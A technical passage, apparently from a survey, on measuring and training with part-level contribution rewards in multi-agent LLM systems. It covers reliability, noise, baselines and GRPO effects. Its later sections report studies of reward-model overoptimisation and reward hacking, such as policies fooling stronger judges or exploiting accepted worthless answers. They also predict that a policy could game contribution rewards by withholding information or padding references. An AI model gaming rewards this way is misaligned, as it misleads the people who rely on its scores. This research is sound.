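We can estimate reliability without labels or a more accurate reference. Chen and colleagues split the continuations from each alternative into odd- and even-numbered halves, calculate the credits separately from each half, and measure the rank correlation between the two sets of credits. The average correlation over many decision points is the *split-half reliability*.

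Let S be the variance of the alternatives' true values and N the noise variance of an average over four continuations. Each half contains only two continuations, so its noise variance is 2N, and the expected correlation between the halves is S/(S + 2N). The table gives the results for the first message in each workflow, with four alternatives and four continuations of each.

| Workflow | Signal S | Noise N | Predicted reliability | Measured reliability |
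|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the two-agent chain to the ten-agent chain, but the signal falls by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and most of its restatements are about equally useful. It would take around 65 continuations per alternative for signal to make up half of the variance in that agent's credits, compared with two for the first agent in the two-agent chain.

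These figures exclude decision points where every alternative had the same value in at least one half, because there was no ranking to compare. In the workflow with two turns per agent, only 163 of 500 points remained. Reports of split-half reliability should therefore include the number of excluded points.

The same test works for contributions measured by removing a part. We measure each contribution several times, split the measurements into halves and correlate the halves across parts or solutions. Each half needs its own measurements of both s(full) and s(without i). If both halves use the same score for the complete solution, they share its error, which makes the correlation across solutions too high. With a deterministic reward model and no re-running, the halves are identical and the correlation is 1, which shows only that the calculation is repeatable. We can instead compare contributions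 from reward models trained from different seeds.

### Ways to reduce the noise

| Method | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, prompt and seed for both versions | Errors that affect both scores alike | Errors specific to one version |
| Repeated scoring | Randomness in the judge's sampling | Fixed errors and variation between runs |
| Repeated continuations | Randomness in later parts, and in a judge that samples | Fixed errors |
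| Several reward models | Chance differences from training | Errors that the reward models share |
| One direct comparison | Differences between separate scoring calls | Preference for a position, coarse verdicts |
| More samples where the spread is large | Wasted measurements | Fixed errors |

Using the same judge and instructions for both versions reduces noise and needs no extra compute. Different judges agree less with one another than a judge does with itself. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Yorke found agreement of 0.76 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1 but only 0.44 to 0.55 between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one judge scored the complete solution and another the ablated one, their disagreement would become part of the measured contribution.

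A shared seed may help less. The judge reads a different text in each call, so its reasoning can soon diverge even if the underlying random numbers are the same. The correlation of 0.8 in the worked case is an assumption, and we can check it by scoring both versions repeatedly in pairs:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-\sigma_{X-Y}^2}{2\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}$$

If the result is near zero, pairing the seeds gains nothing.

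Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation but doesn't always remove it. In Yagubyan's tests, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's usual one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A zero temperature also turns some of the random variation into fixed error, because the judge gives roughly the same score each time, and that score can differ from the average of its possible scores. When we can score each output many times, averaging at a higher temperature may therefore be more accurate.

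**Averaging.** The first few repetitions help most. On average, Yagubyan needed 11 votes to match the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability, and many more for close questions. All n contributions within a solution use the same s(full), so measuring it more precisely improves every estimate. If errors are independent and equally large, the best use of a fixed number of scorings is to score the complete solution √n times as often as each ablated one. With nine parts, scoring the complete solution three times takes 12 scorings instead of 10 and reduces the variance of each contribution by a third, from 2σ² to 1.33σ². This makes the estimated size of each contribution more precise but does not improve the ranking of the parts.

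**Ensembles.** With several reward models, we should calculate the contribution within each one before comparing the results. Suppose three reward models score the complete solution 2.0, 5.0 and −1.0, and the ablated solution 1.5, 4.4 and −1.4. Their scores for the complete solution have a standard deviation of 3, but the contributions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The models differ almost entirely in their overall score level, which cancels when we subtract.

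During training, Banerjee and colleagues penalise changes to the policy more heavily when the scores vary more across reward models. For a contribution reward, the relevant spread is in the contributions, because in this example the spread of the raw scores would make a fairly certain contribution look worthless.

If the errors of m reward models correlate at r, averaging their scores leaves a fraction r + (1 − r)/m of a single model's error variance. With r = 0.5, averaging ten models leaves 55%, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as something to measure alongside the gain from pooling them.

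**Direct comparison.** We can show a judge both versions and ask which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. The judge then applies one reading of its instructions to both texts and can see what is missing. But its verdict may depend on which text comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that even judges with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe preference for one position. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as in Yorke's experiment, balances out this preference but doubles the number of calls. With nine parts, this takes 18 comparisons, while separate scoring takes 10 calls.

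A verdict also contains less information than a score. If a judge chooses the complete solution 60% of the time, we need about 100 independent verdicts to distinguish this from 50% at two standard errors. The percentage also doesn't measure how strongly people would prefer the complete solution. A very consistent judge may choose it every time when only 60% of labellers would, so converting the judge's percentage to log-odds would exaggerate the contribution. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner even where their own separate scores showed almost no difference. Without human judgements of the same answers, we can't tell whether those verdicts reflected a real difference.

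**Uneven sampling.** To measure a difference between two averages, we should divide the samples in proportion to the two standard deviations. Suppose a solver's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 with a plan and 0.4 without one. With 10 runs of each, the estimated contribution has a variance of 0.017. Splitting the same 20 runs into 4 with a plan and 16 without lowers the variance to 0.0125.

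The same idea applies across problems. Yagubyan suggests running 5 to 10 trials to find the close comparisons, then 20 to 50 for those. Ben-Gal and Tong give a proven rule for allocating exact evaluations when the error levels are known, but in practice we have to estimate those levels from a few early samples.

Those early samples can introduce a bias. If we stop measuring a part as soon as its contribution looks high, we keep averages that are high by luck but continue sampling when they are low by luck, so the final averages come out too high. Chen and colleagues' proof that C3 is unbiased therefore requires that the number of continuations not depend on the sampled messages or their rewards. We can avoid the bias by setting the sample sizes from a pilot run and leaving the pilot's scores out of the final contributions.

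## When an error in the ablated score changes what the model learns

A contribution reward can badly mismeasure a part's contribution and still train the part correctly. Suppose a module writes one of two outputs, and the complete solution scores 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second. If the ablated solution scores 0.4, subtracting that score gives rewards of 0.5 and 0.1. If the reward model overrates the ablated solution at 0.8, the rewards become 0.1 and −0.3. The second output now looks harmful, but its reward is still 0.4 lower than the first's, and on average training depends only on this difference.

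### Why the error cancels

Write g_i = ∇ log π_i(y_i | x_i) for the direction that makes part i's output y_i more probable, given what the part could see, x_i. The average update from the contribution reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_i\,g_i]=\mathbb{E}[s(\text{full})\,g_i]-\mathbb{E}[s(\text{without }i)\,g_i]$$

Suppose that, given x_i, the ablated score doesn't depend on y_i. We can then average the two factors in the last term separately, and the average of g_i is zero:

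$$\sum_y \pi_i(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(y\mid x_i)=\sum_y\nabla\pi_i(y\mid x_i)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_i(y\mid x_i)=\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so a reward that is the same for every output produces an average update of zero. The subtracted term therefore doesn't affect the average update, which is the same as with s(full) alone, even if the ablated score is inaccurate.

Castellini and colleagues proved this for the aristocrat utility with a learned reward network, and Li and colleagues proved it for removing one agent from a team. The most general condition, given by Ben-Gal and Tong, is that once we know x_i, also knowing y_i must not change the expected ablated score. The ablated score can therefore vary with the prompt, the outputs of parallel modules, and a judge's random choice of words. Deleting a module's output from a parallel design meets the condition. So does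 re-running a chain without the part, if the new run uses nothing the part wrote.

Errors in s(full) don't cancel. If the reward model scores the solution with the second output 1.0 instead of 0.5, the module learns to write the second output, whatever ablated score we subtract. The local reward in *DeCoRL* has the same weakness, because it scores the module's own output. If the local scores are 0.3 for the first output and 0.8 for the second, and the weights are equal, the second output's final reward is higher by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, although the complete solution is much better with the first. So an error in the local score can harm training more than an equally large error in the ablated score.

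### What the error does to the noise

The ablated score still affects how much single updates vary. Suppose one parameter, a logit, sets the probability of the module's first output, and both outputs are equally likely. Then g_i is 0.5 for the first output and −0.5 for the second. If the ablated score is b, the update is 0.5(0.9 − b) after the first output and −0.5(0.5 − b) after the second. The updates average 0.1 for any b, but their standard deviation is |0.7 − b|/2.

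| Ablated score | Contributions of the two outputs | Mean update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared reward) | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 and −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the true ablated score is 0.4, overrating it by 0.4 cuts the standard deviation of the update to a third, while underrating it by 0.3 doubles the standard deviation. To estimate the mean update with a standard error of 0.05, we need 9 samples with the accurate score, 1 with the overrated score and 36 with the underrated score. With the shared reward, we need 49.

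So the accurate ablated score isn't necessarily the best one to subtract. The best baseline, which both Li and colleagues and Ben-Gal and Tong derive, is a weighted average of the complete solution's scores:

$$b^\star=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_i\|^2\,s(\text{full})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_i\|^2\big]}$$

In the example, the best baseline is 0.7, which removes the noise completely. The weights matter when one output is more likely than the other. If the module writes the first output 90% of the time, the average score is 0.86 but the best baseline is 0.54, because g_i is much larger in magnitude for the unlikely output. Subtracting 0.54 gives an update of 0.036 whichever output the module writes.

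Subtracting the ablated score can also add noise to the gradient estimate. On a harder problem where the two equally likely outputs score 0.3 and 0.1, an ablated score of 0.8 gives a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for the shared reward. Subtraction isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance, although Castellini and colleagues state that their baseline does. According to Li and colleagues, the variance falls if the ablated score is closer to the best baseline than zero is, in a weighted mean-square sense.

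Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of the update into three terms. Let r be the expected reward once we know every part's output, and let b be a baseline that depends only on the prompt and the other parts' outputs. A training signal has the form r − b + ζ, where ζ is random error that averages to zero for any given set of outputs. Then

$$\text{variance}=\underbrace{\text{Var}\big[(r-b^\star)\,g_i\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_i\|^2(b-b^\star)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_i\|^2\,\zeta^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

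Here b\* is the best baseline for the given outputs of the other parts. The first (irreducible) term is the same for every signal of this form. A fixed error in the ablated score changes only the second (mismatch) term, and randomness in a judge or a re-run adds to the third. In the example, the first term is zero, and an ablated score of 0.4 makes the second 0.0225. If repeated measurements of the ablated score vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the third term is 0.0025 and raises the standard deviation of the update only from 0.150 to 0.158.

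The mismatch term also helps reconcile two of Castellini and colleagues' results. They prove that a learned reward network leaves the average update unchanged, yet their larger teams of rovers learned worse policies with the network than with the exact reward. The network's errors depended on what the other rovers did, so the baseline was too high on some runs and too low on others. Their convergence proof guarantees only that training reaches some local optimum in the limit, not that the optimum is good or that training takes a reasonable time.

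### How noisy the signals are in practice

Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise in a team of three agents, all built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The agents all answer the same grade-school math problem, a router picks one of the three answers, and only that answer gets a grade. An agent's removal contribution compares the router's expected result with and without that agent's answer, so it also depends on the grades the other answers would have received.

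One way to fill in those grades is a *doubly robust* estimate. It starts from a predicted grade μ_j for each answer j. If the router picks answer j, which it does with probability p_j, the estimate adds the observed prediction error divided by p_j:

$$\hat g_j=\mu_j+\frac{\mathbf{1}\{j\text{ picked}\}}{p_j}\,(G-\mu_j)$$

Here G is the grade of the picked answer, and the indicator is 1 if the router picked answer j and 0 otherwise. The average is correct even if the predictions are poor, because the division makes up for the times the router picks another answer. But if the router picks an answer only 2% of the time, a prediction error of 0.3 becomes a correction of 15.

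The *hybrid* signal leaves this division out of the ablated score and uses the predictions unchanged. It also reduces the noise from the router's choice by subtracting the predicted grade of the picked answer and adding back the average predicted grade over the router's possible picks. The predictions need no training, because each one is the share of the other sampled answers to the same problem that reach the same final number.

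The table gives the mean squared update under each signal, relative to the shared reward. Values below 1 mean less noise.

| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 | 8.44 |

The exact contribution requires grading all three answers, so it is only a reference here. The doubly robust estimate has the same baseline, so its additional variance must come from the third term. This variance grew during training because the router became more confident and picked some answers very rarely. For the agent that the router picked most often, the ratio after training was 38.8.

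Errors in the hybrid's predictions distort the contribution even after averaging, so the hybrid is a worse measurement than the doubly robust estimate. It is still the better training signal, because those errors don't affect the average update. This advantage depends on the predictions. With the router's own learned predictions, the hybrid's noise ratio was 1.10 instead of 0.73. For the agent that the router picked most, the ratio was 0.93 after training, and even the exact contribution reached only 0.98.

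Low noise is useful only if the average update is correct. Rewarding an agent only when the router picks its answer gave a ratio of 0.60, lower than the hybrid's. However, this reward trains agents to get picked, even if that displaces a better answer from another agent.

Contributions have a larger advantage in bigger teams, where other agents add more noise to the shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong also tested a router that picks uniformly at random, so that no picking probability becomes very small. For one type of agent, the noise ratio of the doubly robust estimate with agreement-based predictions fell from 0.41 in a team of three to 0.15 in a team of six and 0.09 in a team of nine. Less noise permits larger training steps. For plain gradient steps, halving the mean squared update doubles the largest step that still guarantees an improvement on average.

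### When the ablated score depends on the part's output

If the ablated score does depend on y_i, the subtracted term no longer averages to zero. It pushes the part towards outputs that make the ablated solution worse. For two equally likely outputs with full scores s₁ and s₂ and ablated scores b₁ and b₂, the mean update is

$$\tfrac14\big[(s_1-s_2)-(b_1-b_2)\big]$$

The update points the wrong way if the ablated scores differ in the same direction as the full scores, but by more. In the earlier example of leakage, the better plan's full score was higher by 0.10, but its ablated score was higher by 0.13. The mean update is therefore (0.10 − 0.13)/4 = −0.0075, whereas the shared reward would give +0.025. Taking more samples makes the average update more likely to be negative.

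The reward model's errors on damaged text can also change what the planner learns. Suppose two plans are equally good, but the solver refers to one by its step numbers. Deleting that plan leaves broken references, and the reward model takes off 0.2 for them. That plan then earns 0.2 more than the other, so the planner learns to write plans that the solver cites rather than plans that help it more.

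Some dependence is harder to notice. Ben-Gal and Tong's router combines preference-based probabilities with a small chance of picking any answer at random. To remove an agent, we must recompute the picking probabilities from the remaining answers. If we only rescale the old probabilities to sum to 1, they still depend slightly on the removed answer.

A critic that estimates the ablated score can also depend on y_i indirectly if we train it on the current run before using it on that run. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore require the critic to be fixed during the update or trained on other runs.

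Another leak can occur when we sample several outputs for the same prompt, even if no answer affects its own ablated score. Suppose the ablated score for sample 2 uses agreement with all other answers to the problem, including the one the same agent wrote in sample 1. Centring subtracts the rewards of the other samples from each reward, so the agent's answer in sample 1 affects what we subtract from that answer's reward. Ben-Gal and Tong calculated the resulting bias exactly in 40 small simulated systems. The median bias was 17% of the size of the correct gradient, and the largest was 2.1 times its size. The remedy is to exclude all of an agent's answers to the prompt from its baseline.

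### When we replace the full score as well

The guarantee also depends on using the actual s(full). To save compute, we might have a critic predict both scores and subtract one prediction from the other, as COMA does with its central critic. The prediction for the ablated solution can still be a harmless baseline, but the prediction for the complete solution depends on y_i, so its errors affect what the part learns. If the critic predicts 0.7 and 0.8 for the two outputs whose actual scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the mean update is −0.025 instead of 0.1. Ben-Gal and Tong list a difference between two critic predictions as "not guaranteed" to follow the correct gradient. Castellini and colleagues avoid the problem by using the observed reward for the first term and their network only for the second.

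Shapley values have a related problem if we train each module separately and compute the values by removing parts. Most of the comparisons in a Shapley value are between two incomplete solutions. The larger one contains y_i, so an error in its score can depend on y_i and doesn't cancel. Even with perfect scores, such a comparison rewards a module for improving a system with other modules missing, which may not improve the complete system. The guarantee for removal covers only the comparison between the complete solution and the solution without y_i, which is the contribution reward. If we instead replace missing parts with their average behaviour, every comparison gives the correct average update, provided the scores are exact.

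### Clipping and thresholds

The proof assumes that the reward is used unchanged after the ablated score is subtracted. In practice, rewards are often clipped, for example by setting negative contributions to zero. In the first example, an ablated score of 0.4 gives contributions of 0.5 and 0.1, so clipping has no effect and the mean update stays at 0.1. With an ablated score of 0.8, the clipped contributions are 0.1 and 0, and the mean update falls to 0.025. With an ablated score of 0.95, both clipped contributions are zero, so the module learns nothing.

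A threshold can have the opposite effect. If the reward is 1 for any positive contribution and 0 otherwise, both outputs get the same reward with the accurate ablated score of 0.4, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The overrated score of 0.8 happens to separate them correctly.

When later parts behave randomly, clipping can make training favour an output that is worse on average. Suppose one plan always contributes 0.3, while another contributes either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second plan is better, with an average of 0.5. If we cap contributions at 0.3, its average falls to 0.15 and training favours the first plan.

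If the reward model applies a sigmoid to each score before we subtract, the ablated score is still a baseline, and the module learns to raise the sigmoid of the complete solution's raw score. If we apply a sigmoid to the difference instead, the ablated score affects the average update, so an error in it can change what the module learns.

Li and colleagues subtract a running mean from the Thinker's contribution, divide by a running standard deviation, and apply the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which limits the result to between −1 and 1. Their theorem covers the raw difference but not this transformed signal. The distortion from the tanh is probably mild. If answers are graded right or wrong, the running mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.5 (invented but plausible numbers), the Thinker's reward is 1.06 higher for a correct joint answer than for a wrong one when the Solver's solo answer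 was wrong, and 0.87 higher when the solo answer was right. The Thinker therefore learns somewhat more from problems that the Solver can't solve alone.

Limiting extreme corrections can also break the guarantee. Replacing very small picking probabilities with a minimum value before dividing can make the doubly robust estimate less variable, but Ben-Gal and Tong point out that the estimate's average then depends on the errors in the predicted grades. The average also depends on the agent's own answer, which affects all the picking probabilities, so the update may no longer be correct on average.

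### What GRPO does to contributions

GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of samples. Suppose we sample a module m times for the same prompt and all m samples share one ablated score b. Then

$$\frac{(s_j-b)-\text{mean}(s-b)}{\text{std}(s-b)}=\frac{s_j-\text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The ablated score drops out of the update, along with any error in it. The contribution reward and the shared reward give identical updates, so we can save compute by skipping the ablated scoring.

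This happens whenever we resample one module and hold the other modules' outputs fixed. The module still gets a clear signal because only its own output differs between samples, and subtracting the ablated score adds nothing to that signal. The same thing happens if we compute one ablated score per prompt and use it for the whole group.

If the other modules write new outputs for each sample, the ablated scores differ within the group. Centring alone still gives the correct average direction as long as no ablated score depends on any of the module's own samples. This may not hold after dividing by the standard deviation, which now includes the variation in the ablated scores.

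For example, suppose four samples have full scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Under the shared reward, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If their ablated scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and differ only because of error, the contributions are 0.3, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.3, and the advantages become 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. The two samples with full scores of 0.9 now have an average advantage of +0.71 instead of +1. Without division by the standard deviation, they would average 0.2 above the mean under either reward.

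Random errors in a prompt's ablated scores reduce that prompt's influence on training. GRPO weights prompts unevenly under the shared reward too, but with contribution rewards the weights also depend on how inaccurately the reward model scores text with a part removed.

Standardisation can also cancel the noise advantage. In Ben-Gal and Tong's measurements, the hybrid's noise ratio rose from 0.73 to 1.92 when they standardised the rewards as GRPO does, and to 1.61 when they only limited the overall size of each update. Both steps set the scale of an update regardless of how large the rewards were, so they scale the hybrid's smaller updates back up. Groups in which the router's pick is always right, or always wrong, may also raise the ratio. In these groups the shared reward is the same for all samples and produces no update, but the hybrid usually still varies a little, and standardisation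 magnifies that variation.

If we want the benefit of an ablated score that varies within the group, we should centre the contributions without standardising them. Dividing them by a constant we set in advance is also safe, because it scales every update by the same factor.

### A pairwise loss with four scores

*DeCoRL*'s first training phase doesn't use an ordinary policy gradient. Its loss compares a preferred output with a rejected one from a preference dataset:

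$$L(\theta_i)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\big(\Delta R_i-\eta\,\text{KL}(M_i\,\|\,M_{\text{base}})\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here ΔR_i is the module's reward for the preferred output minus its reward for the rejected one, and γ and η are constants. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the module's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, M_base. The contribution's share of the reward gap contains four scores, where w marks the preferred solution and l the rejected one:

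$$\big[s(\text{full}_w)-s(\text{without }i_w)\big]-\big[s(\text{full}_l)-s(\text{without }i_l)\big]$$

If the two solutions differ only in module i's output, removing that output leaves the same ablated solution. The ablated scores, including any errors, cancel when the two contribution rewards are compared, so the gap between the rewards equals the difference between the full scores. The contribution reward then gives the same result as the shared reward, as with GRPO.

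If the other modules' outputs also differ, the ablated scores don't cancel. Suppose the preferred solution scores 0.9 with the module and 0.7 without it, and the rejected one scores 0.6 and 0.3. The contribution gap is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the 0.3 is an error and should be 0.5, the correct gap is +0.1. The baseline proof doesn't apply here, because the gap goes through a sigmoid and a logarithm.

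The printed loss has a more basic problem, however. The dataset's outputs are fixed, and so is the reward model, so ΔR_i doesn't depend on the module's parameters θ_i. Only the KL term does. Writing u for the expression inside the sigmoid, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla L=\gamma\,\eta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla\,\text{KL}(M_i\,\|\,M_{\text{base}})$$

Gradient descent on this loss moves the module towards the reference model. The reward gap affects only how strongly it moves, so the module can't learn which output is better, whether the score is correct or wrong. If the module starts as a copy of the reference model, the KL term and its gradient are both zero, so the first phase changes nothing. The module could learn about quality only in the second phase, which applies GRPO to s(full).

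The code may well differ from the printed formula. Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method for learning from such pairs, includes in its formula the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected outputs, and training changes those probabilities. If *DeCoRL*'s code has a similar term inside the sigmoid, the reward gap at least affects how much each pair counts, and errors in ablated scores matter whenever the other modules' outputs differ. Someone who builds a contribution reward from the paper could avoid this uncertainty by sampling outputs from the module and using C_i in an ordinary policy gradient.

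### The same error in a measurement

This protection does not apply when we use the contribution to judge what a part is worth, because the estimate then includes the full error in the ablated score, with its sign reversed. In the first example, the complete solution scores 0.7 on average and the true ablated score is 0.4, so the module is worth 0.3. If the reward model gives the ablated solution 0.8, the measured value is −0.1. The same error that cut the training noise to a third would lead an engineer to remove a useful module.

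The best estimate for measuring a part's contribution can therefore be a poor choice for training. The doubly robust estimate is too noisy to train on when the router is confident, but its noise averages out over many problems, so its average is the correct contribution. Averaging over more problems does not remove the hybrid's prediction errors.

We can also correct a biased contribution by checking some cases with a more trustworthy evaluation. Let Ĉ be the measured contribution and Y the result of the check, which we run with probability p. The corrected value is Ĉ if we don't check, and

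$$\hat C+\frac{Y-\hat C}{p}$$

if we do. With a measured value of −0.1, a true value of 0.3 and a check on one case in four, the corrected value is −0.1 three times out of four and 1.5 the fourth time, which averages 0.3. Single corrected values are very noisy, so this works for a module's average contribution over many problems but not for its contribution to one solution.

Choosing carefully which cases to check reduces the noise. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on 18,432 logged sets of three answers, with enough budget to grade a quarter of the sets completely. They spent a fifth of the budget on a random pilot to learn where the doubly robust estimate was likely to be wrong, then concentrated the remaining checks there. The squared error, weighted by each contribution's effect on training, was 24% of the error with purely random checks. With perfect knowledge of where the errors were, it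 would have been 5%.

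## How training can exploit the reward

A contribution reward doesn't protect training from the reward model's flaws. When the ablated score is a baseline, the average update is the same as under the shared reward, so each part still learns to raise s(full), whether through better work or through something the reward model wrongly rewards. Subtracting the ablated score also makes the update less noisy, so training may exploit these flaws sooner.

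If one policy writes several parts and receives the contribution rewards for all of them, the ablated scores are no longer baselines, and the policy can also increase its reward by lowering them.

### Overoptimising the complete score

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on a proxy's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

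The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β allows more training before quality declines. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, which *DeCoRL*'s loss also contains, had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

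How far training should go depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which the responses' true rewards are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more training can't raise the limit. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about a quarter. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

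The same rise and fall occurs with language-model judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. Claude's grades aren't ground truth either, but a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose.

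A better judge only partly protects against reward exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason before scoring train better policies, but also that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording that the judge favoured. The judge's agreement with experts did not improve over four rounds of rewriting its criteria, and rose only when it had to write its reasons before its score.

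In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace. A pattern's *exposure* is the rate at which the starting policy writes it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were correct in only 6 of those runs.

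Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and GRPO gives a rewarded response a large advantage. In the version of GRPO that Lyu and colleagues used, if one response in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is 2.47. If four earn it, each has an advantage of 0.94. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training, because the original policy almost never wrote them and exploited nothing within 300 steps. When they blocked one pattern by rule, the policy exploited another in all four runs.

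### A second way to raise a contribution

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias B plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. For a contribution, this gives

$$C_i = \text{true contribution} + B(\text{full}) - B(\text{without } i) + \text{noise}$$

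The bias in the contribution grows if training raises B(full) or lowers B(without i). Modules that run in parallel and train separately can only raise B(full), because module i's output doesn't appear in its own ablated solution. A planner can also lower B(without i) by influencing what the solver writes (leakage). A policy that writes all the parts can lower B(without i) directly, and it can also increase its reward by making the ablated solutions actually worse.

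### When one policy collects every contribution

Suppose a policy writes solutions in three parts and its reward is the sum of their contributions. Response A scores 0.80 when complete and 0.70 without any one part, so it earns 3 × 0.10 = 0.30. Response B scores 0.70 when complete and 0.30 without any one part, so it earns 3 × 0.40 = 1.20. Training favours B, although its complete solution is worse. With n parts, the total is

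$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i = n\Big[s(\text{full}) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(\text{without } i)\Big]$$

The policy gains from any change that lowers the average ablated score by more than it lowers the complete score.

One such change is to withhold information. In *DeCoRL*'s widget example, the final check repeats the hours worked out in earlier steps. This repetition helps a reader, but it also means the solution still works if an earlier step is removed. A policy could get a higher reward by stating each result only once and writing "use the value from step 2" everywhere else, which would make the solution harder to check.

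The policy can also exploit the reward model's penalty for gaps. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.2 when a solution refers to something missing. If each of the three parts mentions the other two, every ablated solution loses 0.2 and the policy earns an extra 0.6 in total, even if the references are useless. Splitting a sentence across two parts would have a similar effect.

If the policy decides how many parts to write, it can also increase its total reward by splitting up necessary work. If removing a calculation lowers the score by 0.8, the calculation receives 0.8 when written as one step, but a total of 4.0 when split into five steps that are all needed.

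All these incentives follow from the formula, but they are predictions, not observed results.

Rewarding each part with its own contribution doesn't remove the problem if the training algorithm credits each choice with all later rewards, as is usual. The first part then receives C₁ + C₂ + C₃. The ablated solutions for the second and third parts both contain the first part, so its wording can lower their scores and thereby raise C₂ and C₃. Crediting each part with only its own contribution removes this incentive. Leakage is still possible unless the later parts are re-run.

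Another solution is to use credits that sum to s(full), as Shapley values do when the empty solution counts as zero. Response A then earns 0.80 in total and B earns 0.70. Lowering an ablated score can move credit from one part to another, but it can't raise the total. A cheaper correction needs no scores beyond those we already have. It divides the discrepancy equally among the parts:

$$C_i' = C_i + \frac1n\Big[s(\text{full}) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} C_j\Big]$$

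Each part of A now earns 0.267 and each part of B earns 0.233. The differences between parts within a solution stay the same. This change protects only the total reward, so an algorithm that ignores earlier rewards could still learn to shift credit towards later parts.

### What happened with step-level rewards

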